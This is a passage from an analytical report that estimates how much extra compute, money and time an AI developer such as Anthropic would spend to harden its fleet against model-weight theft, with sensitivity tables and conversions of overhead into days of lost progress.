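For running protected models in the middle case, the product is 1.08 × 1.05 × 1.05 = 1.19, an overhead of 19%. Doing the same for each part and weighting by its share gives the total:

| Part of the fleet | Share | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serving customers | 30% | 6% | 23% | 23% |
| Experiments | 35% | 5% | 10% | 26% |
| Running protected models | 25% | 8% | 19% | 48% |
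| Training protected models | 10% | 19% | 37% | 76% |
| **Whole fleet** | 100% | 7.5% | 19% | 36% |
| Cost at $40 billion per year | | $3 billion | $8 billion | $14 billion |
| Cost at $50 billion per year | | $4 billion | $9 billion | $18 billion |

The high case requires every input to be bad at once, so it is less likely than the middle one. The total could still exceed the high case, because the table omits time spent waiting for code approval. If four-hour waits between 40-hour jobs added 10% to all enclave work, the middle total would rise from 19% to 23%.

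Frontier developers have recently absorbed price increases of this size. Epoch AI reported in May that GPU-hour prices had risen by about 30% since the start of the year. Anthropic bought more compute despite the increase. But that increase affected every developer that rents GPUs, whereas a developer that is alone in hardening its systems pays 19% more than its rivals.

The middle case would also take most of Anthropic's operating profit. The company's adjusted operating profit, which excludes stock-based pay and some donations, was about $2.5 billion in the third quarter, or 15% of its $17 billion in revenue. The middle case would add 19% to that quarter's compute bill, or $1.9 billion. The low case would cost about $0.7 billion, which the company could afford much more easily.

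### Which input matters most

Changing one input at a time, with the others at their middle values, shows where better evidence would help most:

| Input changed | Total with the low value | Total with the high value |
|---|---|---|
| Wall between enclaves and experiments | 17% | 29% |
| Separate cluster for customers | 14% | 19% |
| CC, inference | 18% | 21% |
| CC, training | 18% | 21% |
| Hardened buildings | 17% | 20% |

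Changing the estimate for the internal wall from its low value to its high one changes the total by about 12 percentage points, more than twice as much as any other input. The wall affects 70% of the fleet, and its high value is nine times its low one. A developer could learn a lot at little expense by replaying its own job records in a simulation that includes the wall, as Google did when it simulated splitting its clusters.

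CC adds less to the total than its benchmarks might suggest because, although it slows training considerably, training protected models takes only a tenth of the assumed fleet. If that share were 30%, and running protected models took only 5%, the middle estimate of the total would rise from 19% to 22%.

Suppose the mostly internal lab that Thiergart and colleagues consider spends 10% of its compute budget on customers, 30% on experiments, 45% on running protected models and 15% on training them. The low, middle and high totals become 9%, 19% and 43%. The middle total barely changes because the lab saves about as much on its customer cluster as it adds in spending on its larger enclaves.

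Hardening only the enclaves, which is closer to what Nevo described, would reduce the totals to about 4%, 8% and 19%. Experiments could then stay in ordinary buildings and keep sharing machines with customer traffic. This would not satisfy the draft and would leave algorithms and experimental results easier to steal. The amount of isolation can therefore change the total cost more than any plausible improvement in encryption.

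### Counting the same cost twice

The price premium for an isolated cloud region already pays for any isolation and special construction the provider has added. For a developer that rents there, the premium therefore replaces the building overhead in the estimate. With a 20% premium on all internal work, the middle total is 31%. Adding the 5% for buildings as well would count part of the cost twice and raise the total to 35%.

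List prices are a weak guide to the cost of SL5, so the construction estimate is more useful for a developer that commissions its own site.

The pooling figures need similar care. A cloud provider's premium may include the cost of spare machines it keeps in a small region, but it does not include the cost of partitions a developer creates within its own fleet. A developer that rents a fixed number of servers also pays for the hours they sit idle at night.

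Some overheads can also share the same idle time. In Larsen and Dean's example, 7% of the fleet is idle before any hardening. Slower jobs could use some of that time without new hardware, provided the GPUs are idle for lack of work rather than broken. Multiplying the overheads ignores this possibility, so the totals are slightly too high.

### Overhead as lost time

Better algorithms let a developer do the same work with less hardware each year. Ho and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimate that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold per year. A developer with a 10% overhead therefore falls behind by the time it takes algorithms to improve by 10%. For an overhead o and a yearly improvement factor g, the delay in days is

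365 × ln(1 + o) / ln(g).

With g = 6, an overhead of 10% equals about 19 days and one of 50% about 83 days.

Growth in hardware offers another way to make the conversion. Josh You reports in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that Anthropic's compute spending is growing about fourfold per year and OpenAI's about threefold. Spending growth includes price changes, but OpenAI's computing power also grew about fourfold per year in 2024 and 2025. If algorithms and hardware both keep improving at these rates, their combined effect grows 24-fold per year, and a developer makes up the overhead sooner.

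| Overhead | Algorithms alone (6×) | Hardware alone (4×) | Both (24×) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7.5% | 15 days | 19 days | 8 days |
| 10% | 19 days | 25 days | 11 days |
| 19% | 35 days | 46 days | 20 days |
| 36% | 63 days | 81 days | 35 days |
| 50% | 83 days | 107 days | 47 days |

Under the middle estimate, the overhead thus sets the developer back roughly three to seven weeks. The developer stays that far behind where it would have been, but the gap doesn't widen as long as progress continues at the same rate.

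That condition is doubtful, because finding better algorithms also takes compute. With a fixed budget and a 19% overhead, a developer can do 84% as much work. If the rate of algorithmic progress rises with the square root of research compute, that rate falls by about 8%. The developer would then lose another 30 days in the first year and more in each later year. The square root is only an example, but if progress depends on compute at all, the delay is longer than the table indicates.

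Faster progress would instead shorten the delays. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) describes an independent analysis according to which Anthropic is developing its AI systems about twice as quickly as a year ago. If algorithms improved 36-fold per year, which is twice as fast as sixfold on a logarithmic scale, the delays in the first column would halve. But losing two weeks could matter more in a faster race.

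Larsen and Dean provide a rough check on the conversion. They estimate that capping capabilities research at 15% of a lab's compute, starting in January 2027, would delay a rapid, AI-driven acceleration of AI research by a year. A cut from the 64% in their example to 15% is a factor of 4.3, which the formula with g = 6 converts to about ten months. The agreement is reassuring but could be a coincidence, because they estimate the effect of a lasting cut at a time when AI does much of the research.

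The largest difficulty is that "progress" has no single measure. OpenAI and Anthropic have both published how their models' pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text before reinforcement learning, has fallen over time. A developer could use this trend to convert lost compute into lost months. But Kaplan points out that pretraining loss doesn't depend on reinforcement learning. It would therefore miss any delay in that stage, which gives models much of their skill at science and programming and would make up much of the Weight Enclaves' workload.

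### Costs outside the percentage

The ban on training one model across several facilities may be less harmful than it first seemed. Epoch AI equates OpenAI's 1.9 gigawatts with about 1.7 million H100s, so a one-gigawatt campus has the computing power of roughly 0.9 million. It could finish a run of 10^26 operations in a little over three days, and one ten times as large in about a month. One such campus could therefore easily have trained most of this year's Claude models, if the standard allows an enclave that large.

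Existing fleets are more scattered than that. Anthropic, for example, rents from Amazon, Google, Microsoft and SpaceX, and its software assigns jobs to whichever chips and clouds suit them. Protected work could not move between sites so freely. A developer might be unable to do a reinforcement learning run that needs GPUs at several sites until it had gathered enough hardware in one place, however much it was willing to pay.

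Suitable chips may also arrive late. Thiergart and colleagues want the accelerator itself to control access to its memory and to verify its code. On NVIDIA's Blackwell chips, both functions depend on a protected area in the CPU. The benchmarks therefore come from chips that fall short of the draft standard, and nobody can yet measure the overhead of chips that meet it.

Epoch AI estimates that AI chips have historically become about 30% more cost-effective each year. If compliant chips came a year behind the best ordinary ones, the same computing power would therefore cost about 30% more, an increase larger than the entire middle estimate. The comparison of older and newer servers at AWS's prices gave only 11%, so a lag may add less to the cost than the trend suggests. If no vendor made a compliant chip, the developer could not solve the problem by spending more.

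Delayed construction could do the most damage to a fast-growing company. If a developer's compute would otherwise quadruple each year, getting all new capacity three months late leaves it with 71% of the compute it planned to have. Until it catches up, this shortfall is equivalent to a 41% overhead. A delay that affected only the hardened part of the fleet would cause a proportionately smaller shortfall.

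The length of such delays may depend on the timing of contracts. Forlini reports that around September 30, Anthropic began committing to leases for a new program of dedicated data centers, with $125.2 billion in rent over five years. Its partners will provide the land, power and buildings. If those buildings go up without space for shielding and guarded entrances, Anthropic could still harden them later, but the construction estimates suggest this would cost at least 2.5 times as much.
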